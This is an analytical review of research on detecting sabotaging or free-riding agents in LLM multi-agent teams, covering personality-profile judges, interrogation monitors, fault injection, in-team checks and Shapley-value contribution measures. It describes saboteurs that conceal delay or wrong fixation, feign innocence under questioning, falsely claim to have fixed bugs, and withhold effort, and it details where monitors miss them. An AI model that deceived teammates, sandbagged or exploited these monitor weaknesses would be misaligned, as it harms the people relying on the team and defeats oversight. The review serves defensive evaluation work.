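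In a worked example from the paper, a decentralised team was answering a history question, and one agent argued for the Battle of Uhud when the right answer was the Battle of Badr. The judge lowered the agent's scores for Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and the agent then evaded a direct question about why it disagreed with the historical consensus. AgentXposed triggered this questioning by comparing the agent's overall score with the team's average, which is a different rule from the one in the paper's method section. Comparison with teammates would catch a saboteur that behaves consistently from the start, but it would also put any lone dissenter under suspicion, even a correct one.

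### Does a human personality model fit a language model?

The case for HEXACO comes from research on people. *Measure what Matters* (2025) supports its argument for using HEXACO on LLMs by noting that high Honesty-Humility often predicts ethical decisions. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) cites work that links Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness to the success of software development teams.

LLMs may not have the HEXACO traits in a sense comparable to people. Psychologists derived HEXACO from studies of European and Asian languages, and *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) repeated that kind of study with LLM agents in place of people. Ten factors fitted the agents' answers better than HEXACO's six. When the population of agents was less diverse, no Honesty-Humility factor emerged.

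AgentXposed treats a changing profile as a warning sign, so it also depends on honest agents having stable profiles. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that LLMs' scores varied widely between measurements and changed with the input. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), by contrast, reports that a model tends to score the same on an identical test, though less so when the input varies. In a team discussion the input varies with every message, so an honest agent's profile may change too.

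Much of this research asks models to describe themselves, which AgentXposed avoids, and these descriptions can be a poor guide to behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical LLM behaviour, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. Then 151 people and three LLM judges rated the models' replies to ordinary requests. The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The LLM judges' ratings matched the human ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.51.

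These results support Xie and colleagues' choice to have a judge read an agent's behaviour instead of asking the agent to describe itself. But on a trait close to general helpfulness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and only 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, since it rests on 25 models and a single test. If it holds, an LLM judge may partly share an agent's flattering view of itself, which would help a saboteur stay hidden.

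Xie and colleagues tried to show that HEXACO matters by replacing it with two other personality models. Averaged over all behaviours and structures, AgentXposed found 68% of the saboteurs with HEXACO, 61% with the Myers-Briggs types and 55% with the Big Five, a widely used model without a separate honesty trait. However, the judge's instructions also differed. The HEXACO instructions listed overcomplication, irrelevant factors, opinions stated as facts and attempts to steer the team towards poorer solutions as signs to look for, which is close to a list of the four behaviours under test. The Big Five instructions mostly described what high or low trait scores might mean. HEXACO's better result may come from its list of signs and have little to do with personality. Giving the same list to all versions, and to a judge that scores no traits, would settle the question.

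### Which saboteurs AgentXposed caught

The researchers tested detection on logs of the MMLU discussions. Each cell gives F1, with recall in brackets.

| Saboteur's behaviour | Layered | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 80.5% (77.5%) | 77.9% (75.0%) | 77.6% (73.8%) |
| Reframing misalignment | 74.2% (70.0%) | 72.9% (68.8%) | 71.6% (66.3%) |
| Fake injection | 73.0% (67.5%) | 71.1% (66.3%) | 72.5% (67.5%) |
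| Execution delay | 70.3% (63.8%) | 66.7% (60.0%) | 64.8% (56.3%) |

AgentXposed did much better against saboteurs that made no effort to hide. In centralised teams, its F1 exceeded 89% both for an agent that confidently stated made-up facts and for one with an openly manipulative personality, adapted from PsySafe. Concealment therefore lowered F1 by at least 11 points, and by over 20 in the case of delay.

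The samples in Xie and colleagues' study are too small to support their conclusion that layered teams make saboteurs easier to detect, perhaps because clearer roles make odd behaviour stand out. Every recall figure is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests 80 saboteurs for each combination of team structure and behaviour, and the precision figures fit that total exactly. For fixation in layered teams, 62 correct accusations and 12 false ones give the published recall of 77.5% and precision of 83.8%. With 80 cases, each recall figure has a margin of error of 9 to 11 points. Under delay, 51 saboteurs were found in layered teams and 45 in decentralised ones. Even with all four behaviours combined, recall is 70% in layered teams and 66% in decentralised ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

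The difference between behaviours is better supported. Across the three structures, AgentXposed found about 181 of 240 saboteurs that used fixation (75%) but only 144 of 240 that used delay (60%). The paper's text obscures this difference by stating that F1 in decentralised teams stayed above 71% for every attack, when it was 64.8% for delay.

The number of false accusations hardly varied, at 12 to 16 per cell. If each team had three agents, as the published role descriptions imply for layered and centralised teams, AgentXposed wrongly accused 7.5% to 10% of the honest agents. One in three agents would then have been malicious, and such a high base rate raises precision.

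A personality judge has trouble detecting delay because a delaying agent does behave like a careful colleague. Delay is much easier to detect from token use. On MMLU, a delaying agent left the accuracy of a decentralised team almost unchanged, at 83% compared with 85%, but raised token use by 68%. Across all datasets and structures, delay increased token use by 15% to 83%, while no other behaviour raised it by more than 26%. Monitoring token use would therefore complement AgentXposed well, since it would detect the saboteur that the profile most often misses, though it would miss most of the others. The published totals cover the whole team, so identifying the saboteur would require a separate count for each agent. They also don't show how much token use varies between ordinary questions, which is needed to calculate the false alarm rate.

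These results all come from GPT-4o-mini agents, apparently with GPT-4o as the judge, and the rates could be higher or lower with newer models. Honest GPT-4o-mini teams got about 15% to 24% of the MMLU questions wrong, so a saboteur that argues for a wrong answer can look like an honest agent making a mistake. It would stand out among agents that rarely err. But a more capable saboteur could also answer questions more consistently, and sabotage by delay does not depend on anyone making a mistake.

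### A retest, and better questions

Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, ran AgentXposed with its published prompts on a different problem: agents writing posts and comments modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some agents contributed in good faith, while others secretly promoted products, pushed a political view, spread spam or tried to extract information such as passwords. The agents ran on three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one of which, Qwen3-8B, also served as the judge.

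AgentXposed caught 47% of the malicious agents and wrongly flagged 24% of the honest ones. A single prompt asking the same judge to read the post and name the most likely intent caught 50% and wrongly flagged only 6%, so the three rounds of questions made the result worse. On a second dataset, in which agents pose as recruiters or journalists to extract confidential information, AgentXposed did slightly better than the single prompt, with an F1 of 79.5% against 77.1%.

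AgentXposed's performance depended heavily on the choice of judge. Al-Lawati and colleagues also used a composite score that rewards both flagging a malicious agent and identifying its aim. AgentXposed scored about 0.5 on this measure with Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, but only 0.06 with Mistral-7B, presumably because Mistral-7B rarely changed its trait scores enough to cross the threshold. A threshold of 1 evidently means different things with different judges, so a defender would have to set the threshold separately for each one.

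Their own system, Bot-Mod, keeps the interrogation and drops the personality profile. It asks up to three questions drawn from research on investigative interviews:

- an unexpected question about how the agent went about its work;
- a request for details that a moderator can check;
- a confident claim about the agent's hidden aim, which the agent has to correct.

Bot-Mod does not ask a judge whether an answer sounds honest. It gives the monitor's model five roles in turn, one for genuine participation and one for each malicious aim, and computes how probable the agent's actual answer would be in each role. It then updates the probability *P* of each intent *t* after answer *k*:

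*P*ₖ(*t*) ∝ *P*ₖ₋₁(*t*) · exp(*β*[*ℓ*ₖ(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)]).

Here *ℓ* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in that role, *μ* is the usual value for that kind of question and role, and *β* = 15.4 is a weight fitted on training data. If *ℓ* − *μ* is 0.1 higher for the role of a hidden promoter than for that of a genuine participant, the odds of promotion over genuine participation rise by a factor of *e*^1.54, or about 4.7. Bot-Mod stops after three questions, or sooner if either the probability that the agent is honest or the probability that it is malicious reaches 98%.

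Bot-Mod caught 67% of the malicious agents with a false alarm rate of 9%. In communities not used for fitting, it caught 58% with a false alarm rate of 7%. Its performance depended largely on how the questions were worded. The composite score was 0.61 with no questions and 0.74 with Bot-Mod's own questions. Reid-style questions like AgentXposed's raised it only to 0.64, no more than random questions did.

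An agent can also prepare for questioning. Al-Lawati and colleagues told the malicious agents to act harmless if a moderator questioned them. An ordinary LLM judge that read the answers to Bot-Mod's questions was misled, and its recall fell from 64% to 53%. Bot-Mod's recall rose slightly, from 67% to 71%, because an abrupt show of innocence differs from how a genuine participant answers. AgentXposed's recall stayed at 47%.

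Bot-Mod considers only the five intents on its list, and none of them covers wasting a team's time or steering it towards a poorer solution. A developer could add roles for Xie and colleagues' four behaviours, but no one has yet tested whether Bot-Mod can distinguish a delaying agent from a thorough one. It also needs about 18 calls to the monitor's model for each post. With Mistral-7B as the monitor, the false alarm rate rose to 35–40%.

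### Redirecting or removing the suspect

Xie and colleagues tested two responses to an accusation. In redirection, the system poses as the client, reminds the suspect of its role and the task, and lets it continue. In removal, the system drops the suspect from the team. They tested both on five datasets, but only against suboptimal fixation.

Removal worked better on knowledge and arithmetic questions, where it raised accuracy by around 10 points in several settings. But on HumanEval, teams in all three structures were less accurate after removal than if they had kept the saboteur. Redirection improved HumanEval accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The researchers suggest that programming benefits from more agents. Another likely reason is that removal also takes away a role. A layered team consists of an analyst, a solver and a validator, and without the solver, no agent is assigned to write the first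 version of the program. The effect of removal would then depend on how much the team needed the suspect's role.

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both responses against other attacks. The table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini agents that produced wrong or malicious output after three rounds, so lower is better. CSQA is a set of common-sense questions.

| Attack | No defence | Redirection | Removal |
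|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments, CSQA | 59.3% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| Misleading arguments, MMLU | 41.0% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Misleading arguments, GSM8K | 18.0% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 27.0% | 25.3% |

Redirection and removal both helped against malicious tools and poisoned memory, but they did little against misleading arguments on MMLU and made results worse on GSM8K. Removal doubled the share of agents with wrong answers on GSM8K and cut the accuracy of the team's majority vote from 81.7% to 65.0%. With Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, redirection reduced the success rate of malicious tools from 14.3% to 5.0%, and removal to 7.7%. Neither response changed the results of the other attacks on this model by more than 4 percentage points.

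Both retests come from researchers promoting a rival system, who may have put less work into tuning AgentXposed than into tuning their own. But Zhou and colleagues identify a problem that better tuning would not solve. By the time a system removes a saboteur, some honest agents may already believe the saboteur's claims, and they go on repeating them. On GSM8K, where most agents were right to begin with, false accusations may have done further damage by removing agents that had the correct answer.

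## Teammates that check each other's work

AgentXposed and Bot-Mod rely on an outside judge, but the members of a team are often better placed to notice a fault. They see each other's answers and actions during the work and can correct a mistake before it reaches the final result. In one experiment, two simple checks restored almost all the accuracy that a team had lost because of a faulty programmer. But in another, where agents had to act and talk at the same time, telling them to look for culprits reduced the output of healthy teams by about a third.

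### Planting errors in a working team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much a team loses when one member makes mistakes. Their agents ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, so the exact losses are now of historical interest. They planted the mistakes in two ways:

- **AutoTransform** rewrites an agent's role description. The agent still does its job but slips in errors that are hard to notice.
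- **AutoInject** leaves the agent alone and intercepts its messages. By default, it alters every message and replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences with faulty ones.

AutoTransform is closer to a real saboteur, but it gives researchers little control over the error rate. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to put syntax errors into 20% of its lines of code, it put them into 1.6% on average. When they asked for 40%, it averaged 9.5%, with individual results ranging from zero to 90%.

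The researchers tested both methods on six existing team designs, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, agents pass work down a chain. A flat team is what earlier sections called decentralised. A hierarchical team, the closest to the layered structure, has one agent above peers that talk to each other. The tasks were the HumanEval programming problems, 50 trick arithmetic questions, 100 translations from Chinese, and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better.

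### What each communication structure loses

The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, no fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | GPT-4o, no fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

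The losses are points on the 100-point scale, although the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. Huang and colleagues attribute the ranking to what the top agent sees. In a hierarchy, it receives several answers to the same subtask, so a sound answer can outweigh a faulty one, whereas an agent in a chain has only what the previous agent passed on.

This explanation has more to do with duplicated work than with rank, and the programming results also suggest that a second solution protects a team better than a hierarchy does. In MAD, a hierarchical team, two debaters each propose a solution and a judge decides. With AutoInject and GPT-3.5, its score fell only 8.5 points, from 62.2 to 53.7. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical team, relies on a critic to catch the solver's mistakes, and it lost 23.2 points. MetaGPT, a chain, also lost 23.2 points, though from a lower starting score.

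Outside programming, the comparison includes very few teams. One chain design and one flat design only write code, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT alone represents chains and a two-agent team called Camel alone represents flat teams. Any weakness in MetaGPT's prompts therefore counts as a weakness of chains. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes the effects of prompts and structure, and they ran a cleaner test with four agents on the arithmetic questions. When a leader coordinated three workers, the score fell from 36 to 30 with AutoTransform and to 28 with AutoInject. When all four talked to each other, it fell from 28 to 20 and 16. With 50 questions, the team with a leader lost three or four correct answers and the flat team lost four or six, a difference too small to show which structure is more resilient.

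Hierarchical teams also lost the fewest points when the researchers switched to Llama-3.1-70B, but whether linear or flat teams lost more depended on the type of fault. With AutoTransform, linear teams lost 61.9 points and flat teams lost 37.8, while with AutoInject, linear teams lost 35.1 and flat teams lost 40.2.

Newer work complicates the ranking further. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injected communication faults into three team structures across 100 tasks and found that the flat structure had an advantage, mostly at a single stage of the work. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), another fault-injection study, found that designs that send work back for revision neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. It also found that stronger models were not always more robust. There is therefore better evidence that one-way chains are weak than that hierarchies are superior.

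A hierarchy also depends on its top members working properly. In one test, Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to corrupt one or two members of an AgentVerse team. The team got 16% of the arithmetic questions right when only the solver was corrupted, 14% when the solver and critic were, and 2%, or one question out of 50, when the solver and planner were.

### Errors that teammates overlook

A faulty member did the most damage in programming, where the average loss was 22.6 points. The loss was 9.9 points in arithmetic, 5.4 in judging chatbot answers and 4.7 in translation.

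Teammates noticed some programming errors much more easily than others. Syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, lowered the average GPT-3.5 score from 64.7 to 47.8. Logic errors, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, lowered it to 39.2. In Self-collaboration, a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester, syntax errors barely lowered the score (from 76.2 to 75.6) because the system runs its code through a compiler. The compiler didn't help with logic errors, which lowered the system's score to 40.9.

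Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent's reassuring comments could also mislead its teammates in all six teams. In one example, an agent pointed out a bug, and the faulty programmer returned the program with the bug still in it and a comment claiming to have fixed it. The first agent then approved the code.

Longer discussion did not solve the problem. With injected errors, Camel's successful conversations averaged 8.9 rounds and its failed ones averaged 11.6. An obvious error sometimes helped. In one Camel run, a teammate spotted the injected error and asked for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned.

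### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two ways to make teams check more carefully. The Challenger adds two things to every agent's role description: a warning that a malicious agent has joined the team, and an instruction to check incoming messages for deliberate errors before doing its own work. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, reads it along with the conversation so far, and rewrites it if it seems to contain deliberate errors.

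They tried both on programming, using one linear team and one flat team. The figures for Camel with faults come from *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Team and fault | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both | Loss recovered by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 | |
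| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 96% |
| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 93% |
| Camel, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 | 55% |
| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 59% |

The paper's abstract claims that these defences recovered "up to 96.4%" of the errors made by faulty agents. The figure is really the share of lost accuracy that one team regained under one kind of fault:

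(75.0 − 43.3)/(76.2 − 43.3) ≈ 96.4%.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, Self-collaboration solved 125 of the 164 HumanEval problems with no faulty agent, 71 with a faulty coder, and 123 when both defences were added. Camel regained little more than half of what it had lost. One likely reason is that Self-collaboration already had a tester and a compiler, while Camel has only two agents, one of which writes all the code.

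The Inspector can correct a team's work without identifying which agent is at fault. It runs on the same model as its teammates and can solve much of the task itself, so it acts as a second programmer. If it wrongly suspects a correct message, it does harm only when its own version is worse. Teams without a faulty member lost at most 1.6 points under any of the defences, although every message required an extra model call. However, an Inspector that can rewrite everything is an attractive target, and a compromised one could do more damage than the agents it oversees.

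The scores match those from the earlier GPT-3.5 runs, so the defences were apparently tested only against GPT-3.5 saboteurs. Huang and colleagues observed that these agents gradually lost track of the instruction to make mistakes and followed their teammates' requests for corrections instead. Some of the recovery may therefore have happened because the saboteur stopped introducing errors. GPT-4o followed its hidden instructions more consistently, and AutoTransform lowered linear teams' scores by 37.1 points with GPT-4o, compared with 17.4 with GPT-3.5.

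### A kitchen with no pause for checking

An Inspector can rewrite a message because the team waits for it, but the agents in Heo and colleagues' cooking game don't wait. The game is a version of the video game Overcooked. Four agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, have 180 seconds and at most 250 actions to serve as many onion-and-tomato soups as possible. Player 1 fetches onions and Player 2 fetches tomatoes. Player 3 slices them and carries the slices to the pots, and Player 4 cooks and serves.

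The players chat while they work. One call to the model chooses a player's next target, and a separate call writes the player's messages. When a program detects a sign of trouble, such as a stalled pot or a player going round in circles, it prompts an agent to speak but doesn't identify the problem. The agent has to work out the problem from the map, the chat and a record of everyone's recent actions.

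In episodes with an uncooperative agent, it is always Player 2. Heo and colleagues gave it one of three hidden personas, each of which calls for a different comparison:

- **The Reneger** agrees to a task in the chat and then does a different one. A teammate can catch it by comparing what this one agent promised with what it did next.
- **The Misallocator** does its own job but also takes over parts of other players' jobs, and calls this efficient when challenged. A teammate has to compare who is doing what with who is supposed to do it. The number of pairs of agents grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from 6 pairs among four agents to 45 among ten.
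- **The Disruptor** keeps its word and stays in its role, but leaves ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. Any single placement looks harmless. A teammate has to follow the ingredients over many steps to see why the line has slowed down.

The fourth condition was a fully cooperative team. The experiment ran 30 episodes for each combination of the four conditions, three kitchen layouts and two versions of the chat instructions, for a total of 720. The table gives the results under the milder chat instructions. "First awareness" is the first action step at which a teammate reported a breakdown, named Player 2 or proposed to rearrange the work. The last two columns count episodes with at least one message of that kind.

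| Player 2's persona | Soups served | First awareness | Correction directed at Player 2 | Same message also describes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 7.4 | | | |
| Reneger | 6.0 | step 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | step 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | step 77 | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor did by far the most damage. It significantly reduced the number of soups in all three layouts, while the Reneger did so in one and the Misallocator in none. The Disruptor also did the most damage and took the longest to be noticed when the researchers switched to the larger GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3.5. It reduced the number of soups by between 36% and 54%, depending on the model.

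In 64 of the Disruptor's 90 episodes, teammates responded by making the same request at least twice without adding anything new, typically asking Player 2 to bring tomatoes. When they described a problem, they mentioned the missing slices but overlooked the tomatoes on the far table.

They handled the Reneger better, partly because they stopped relying on it. In 48% of the corrective messages in those episodes, the speaker changed its own plans, for instance by saying it would do the promised job itself. This works even if the Reneger never changes its behaviour.

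### Does a diagnosis help the team recover?

Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover only when a single message both directs a correction at the culprit and describes what went wrong. This is plausible because a player who learns that the tomatoes are on the wrong table can fetch them, which they couldn't work out from another order to Player 2. The published averages support the conclusion for only one of the three personas.

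In Reneger episodes with such a message, teams served 6.4 soups on average, compared with about 4.8 in those with only a bare correction (calculated from the published figures). The averages were 6.4 and about 5.9 for the Misallocator, and 5.0 and about 4.6 for the Disruptor. Scores varied by more than two soups from one episode to the next, so the differences for the Misallocator and Disruptor could easily be due to chance.

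It is also unclear whether better messages lead to better results or the other way around. In about 11 Reneger episodes, a message named Player 2, described the fault and gave an order. These teams served 8.7 soups on average, well above the 7.4 served by teams with no uncooperative agent. A good message is very unlikely to have made a team with a Reneger better than a team without one, so these episodes may have taken place in an easier layout or gone well for other reasons.

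The experiment also rules out the simplest repair, telling the culprit to change, because the researchers fixed Player 2's behaviour. Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 saboteurs, by contrast, sometimes complied when teammates asked for corrections. Real uncooperative agents probably include some that respond to correction and some that don't. An agent that has misunderstood its role might improve as soon as a teammate corrects it, in which case the bare corrections that did little in this kitchen would be enough.

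### When an order counts as an accusation

The 88% to 97% in the table include any message that directs a correction at Player 2, whether or not it blames Player 2 for the problem, so they don't measure attribution. The researchers' example of a message that meets every criterion tells Player 2 that the pot has stalled and that Player 2 should take over. The pots are Player 4's job, so the message doesn't identify who caused the problem.

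The chat instructions encourage such messages. They require an agent that has been prompted to speak to address one specific player by name, preferably the one whose role covers the problem. Since Player 2 supplies the tomatoes, a shortage of tomatoes should lead to a message to Player 2 whoever is at fault. Even speakers who chose a teammate at random would often meet the criterion. Each speaker has three teammates to choose from, so the chance that at least one of six corrective messages goes to Player 2 is

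1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91%.

Heo and colleagues coded messages only from episodes with an uncooperative agent, so they did not measure how often teams direct corrections at Player 2 when every agent cooperates. Without that baseline, they can't show that teams actually identify the uncooperative agent.

A small pilot study suggests that how quickly teams identify a saboteur may depend on which player it is. The researchers moved the hidden persona to each of the other players, with 15 episodes per position. Teams took until step 72 to name a Disruptor in Player 1's position and step 77 in Player 2's, but until step 118 for Player 4 and step 138 for Player 3. The researchers suggest that teams first blame the two players who supply the ingredients. If this is right, part of the apparent success against Player 2 comes from putting the Disruptor in a position that teammates suspect early.

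The lower rates, which range from 31% to 61%, come from a stricter test, but they do not measure correct diagnosis either. A message passes if it describes the state of the kitchen, and a teammate can describe a shortage without knowing its cause.

### The price of vigilance

Heo and colleagues also tested a stronger chat instruction. The milder version asks agents to point out bottlenecks and raise them with the relevant player. The stronger one tells them to name the responsible player, state what they have observed and give one corrective order. It also mentions the three behaviours under test (broken promises, role takeovers and badly placed items) as possible causes.

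The paper's two sets of scores for the milder instruction don't agree. The first comes from the direct comparison of the two instructions, which used 30 episodes per condition. The second comes from the test of different models and combines results from the three layouts.

| Player 2's persona | Milder instruction, direct comparison | Milder instruction, pooled results | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
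| Cooperative | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

In the direct comparison, the stronger instruction raised the score of teams with a Disruptor from 2.7 to 4.8 soups. Compared with the pooled results, the gain is only 0.1 soups. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two baselines, and the paper does not explain it, so the benefit is doubtful.

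Healthy teams lost 37.5% of their soups in the direct comparison, or 32% measured against the pooled score. In the chat logs, agents treated ordinary delays as a teammate's failure and issued unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the player who wrote it and the one who responded, though the delay would often have resolved without it.

This explanation does not fully account for the results under the stronger instruction, where healthy teams served 5.0 soups and teams with a Reneger or a Misallocator served 6.5. Unnecessary corrections may waste time, but it is hard to see why a team would do better with an uncooperative member than without one.

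Whether the stronger instruction is worth using depends on the base rate. Suppose a share *p* of episodes has a Disruptor and the rest are healthy. Using the direct comparison, the instruction gains 2.1 soups in the first case and loses 3.0 in the second, so it pays off only if

2.1*p* > 3.0(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to exceed 59%. With the pooled figures, it would have to exceed 96%. Few developers would run a team in which they expected sabotage that often.

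The Challenger and the Inspector barely reduced the accuracy of healthy teams because Huang and colleagues scored the finished program, regardless of how long the checking took. In the kitchen, checking took time the players needed for cooking. Checking therefore hurts performance least where work can wait between steps, such as when one agent hands a finished file to the next.

Teams can also be protected without anyone trying to identify a bad agent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that agents tend to compromise between expert and non-expert views. This made teams more robust to adversarial members, but it also diluted the contribution of their best members and reduced performance by up to 37.6%.

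For a fast task, Heo and colleagues recommend watching for evidence that builds up over time, such as a drift in the stock of ingredients, before anyone speaks. This could work well, judging by a rule they wrote to check that the Disruptor behaved as intended. The rule flags an item if its table is at least two squares further than necessary from the next workstation. It flagged 29.6% of the Disruptor's relevant steps and only 2.1% of those in healthy teams.

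If Player 2 puts down ten items and its violations are independent, a program that raises the alarm after the second flag would catch about 84% of Disruptors and wrongly accuse about 2% of cooperative players, without interrupting anyone before then. So a map and a distance rule can fairly easily detect the behaviour that the agents found hardest to explain. Writing such a rule requires knowing where each item should go, which is simple in a kitchen with a fixed recipe but much harder in open-ended work such as research or software design.

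## Measuring what each agent contributes

A free rider may break no rule that a program could check. It can send a few polite, accurate messages, agree with a teammate's solution and leave the rest of the work to others. A monitor that looks for lies, threats or bad advice will find none in this transcript. The defender has to look for work the agent did not do, either by estimating how the team would have done without the agent or by comparing the agent's actions with its promises.

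The calculations work well when a defender can rerun the team or knows the best possible result. Researchers have also shown that some models withhold help without being told to. But these experiments measure the behaviour of whole teams or models. The researchers didn't plant one free rider among honest agents and count how often a measure of contribution exposed it, so there is no recall or false alarm rate from these experiments for this kind of evidence.

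### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Let *N* be the full team and *v*(*S*) the score that a group of agents *S* gets when it works without the others. The leave-one-out contribution of agent *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

Suppose agents A and B each score 0.6 alone and also 0.6 together, because they solve the same problems, while agent C adds nothing. Removing any one of the three leaves the score at 0.6, so all three have a leave-one-out contribution of zero. A defender who relied on this measure would accuse A and B, who are honest, along with C, the free rider.

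The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this problem. If the agents join the team one at a time, each agent's credit is the change in the team's score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

| Joining order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
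| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

For a team of *n* agents, the general formula is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

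*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values as a training signal for agent teams, partly on the grounds that duplicating a teammate's work earns almost no credit. But in the example, B solves the same problems as A independently and gets half the credit. If B could only copy A's answers, it would score zero alone and have a Shapley value of zero. Shapley values therefore distinguish an agent that can do the same work independently from one that only copies, but only if the defender runs B without A.

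A saboteur that lowers its teammates' scores can have a negative Shapley value, but one with an essential role may appear valuable. Suppose a team solves 50% of its problems with a sabotaging programmer, would solve 80% with an honest one, and can solve none without a programmer. The saboteur's leave-one-out contribution is 0.5, but its contribution relative to an honest replacement is −0.3. For essential roles, the defender should therefore replace the agent with a substitute when measuring its contribution, instead of just removing it.

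### The cost of rerunning the team

To compute exact Shapley values, a defender needs a score for every possible subgroup of agents. A team of *n* agents has 2ⁿ subgroups, which is 128 for 7 agents and over a million for 20.

*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of subgroups to test in a team of seven agents that trades shares. Three analysts read the market data, three other agents turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader makes the decision. A subgroup can only trade if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent, so only 7 × 7 = 49 subgroups need testing. The others score zero.

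The second way to reduce model calls is to reuse answers. Each analyst's report is the same whichever teammates are present, so it needs only one call. Each outlook agent needs seven calls, one for each possible set of analysts, and the trader needs 49. The total is 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 calls, compared with 448 if every agent ran again in every subgroup, and the Shapley values were the same.

These savings rely on work flowing in one direction and on an agent always giving the same answer to the same input. Neither holds for a team that discusses its work back and forth.

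An agent's Shapley value also depends on its role in the team. If all 49 working subgroups traded equally well, the trader would get 64% of the credit and each of the other six agents about 6%, regardless of effort. Comparing an agent with others in the same role, or with its own earlier record, is therefore fairer than comparing it with the whole team.

Every five trading days, Xia and colleagues used the values to choose which agent's prompt to rewrite. Returns were higher than with fixed prompts for all four stocks in both three-month test periods. They did not compare this with rewriting a randomly chosen agent's prompt, so the gain may have come from the rewriting rather than the choice of agent.

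For other teams, a defender can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders. In the example with A, B and C, the standard error of A's value would be 0.03 with 100 orders. For 20 agents, 100 orders require at most 2,000 subgroup tests.

Each test is still noisy, which is why *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rerunning altered teams as expensive and unstable. Suppose a team solves 80% of its tasks with an agent and 75% without it. The defender would need about 530 tasks in each condition to reduce the margin of error to that five-point difference. Long projects add a further difficulty because, as *Shapley-Coop* (2025) points out, the benefit of an agent's work may not appear until much later.

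### Metering cost and output

Metering each agent's resource use takes much less computation. The platform records each agent's tokens, model calls, time and messages, and the defender compares these with what the agent delivered. High resource use with little delivered work suggests delay, which sharply raised token use in Xie and colleagues' teams. Very low use may indicate a free rider.

But spending and visible activity can be poor measures of value. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes propose strategies and vote on each other's proposals, and the system selects an agent to do the task. Without shared memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value in every setting, although the system did not always select it most often. Much of its contribution came from judging other agents' proposals, so counting only completed tasks would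 have underrated it.

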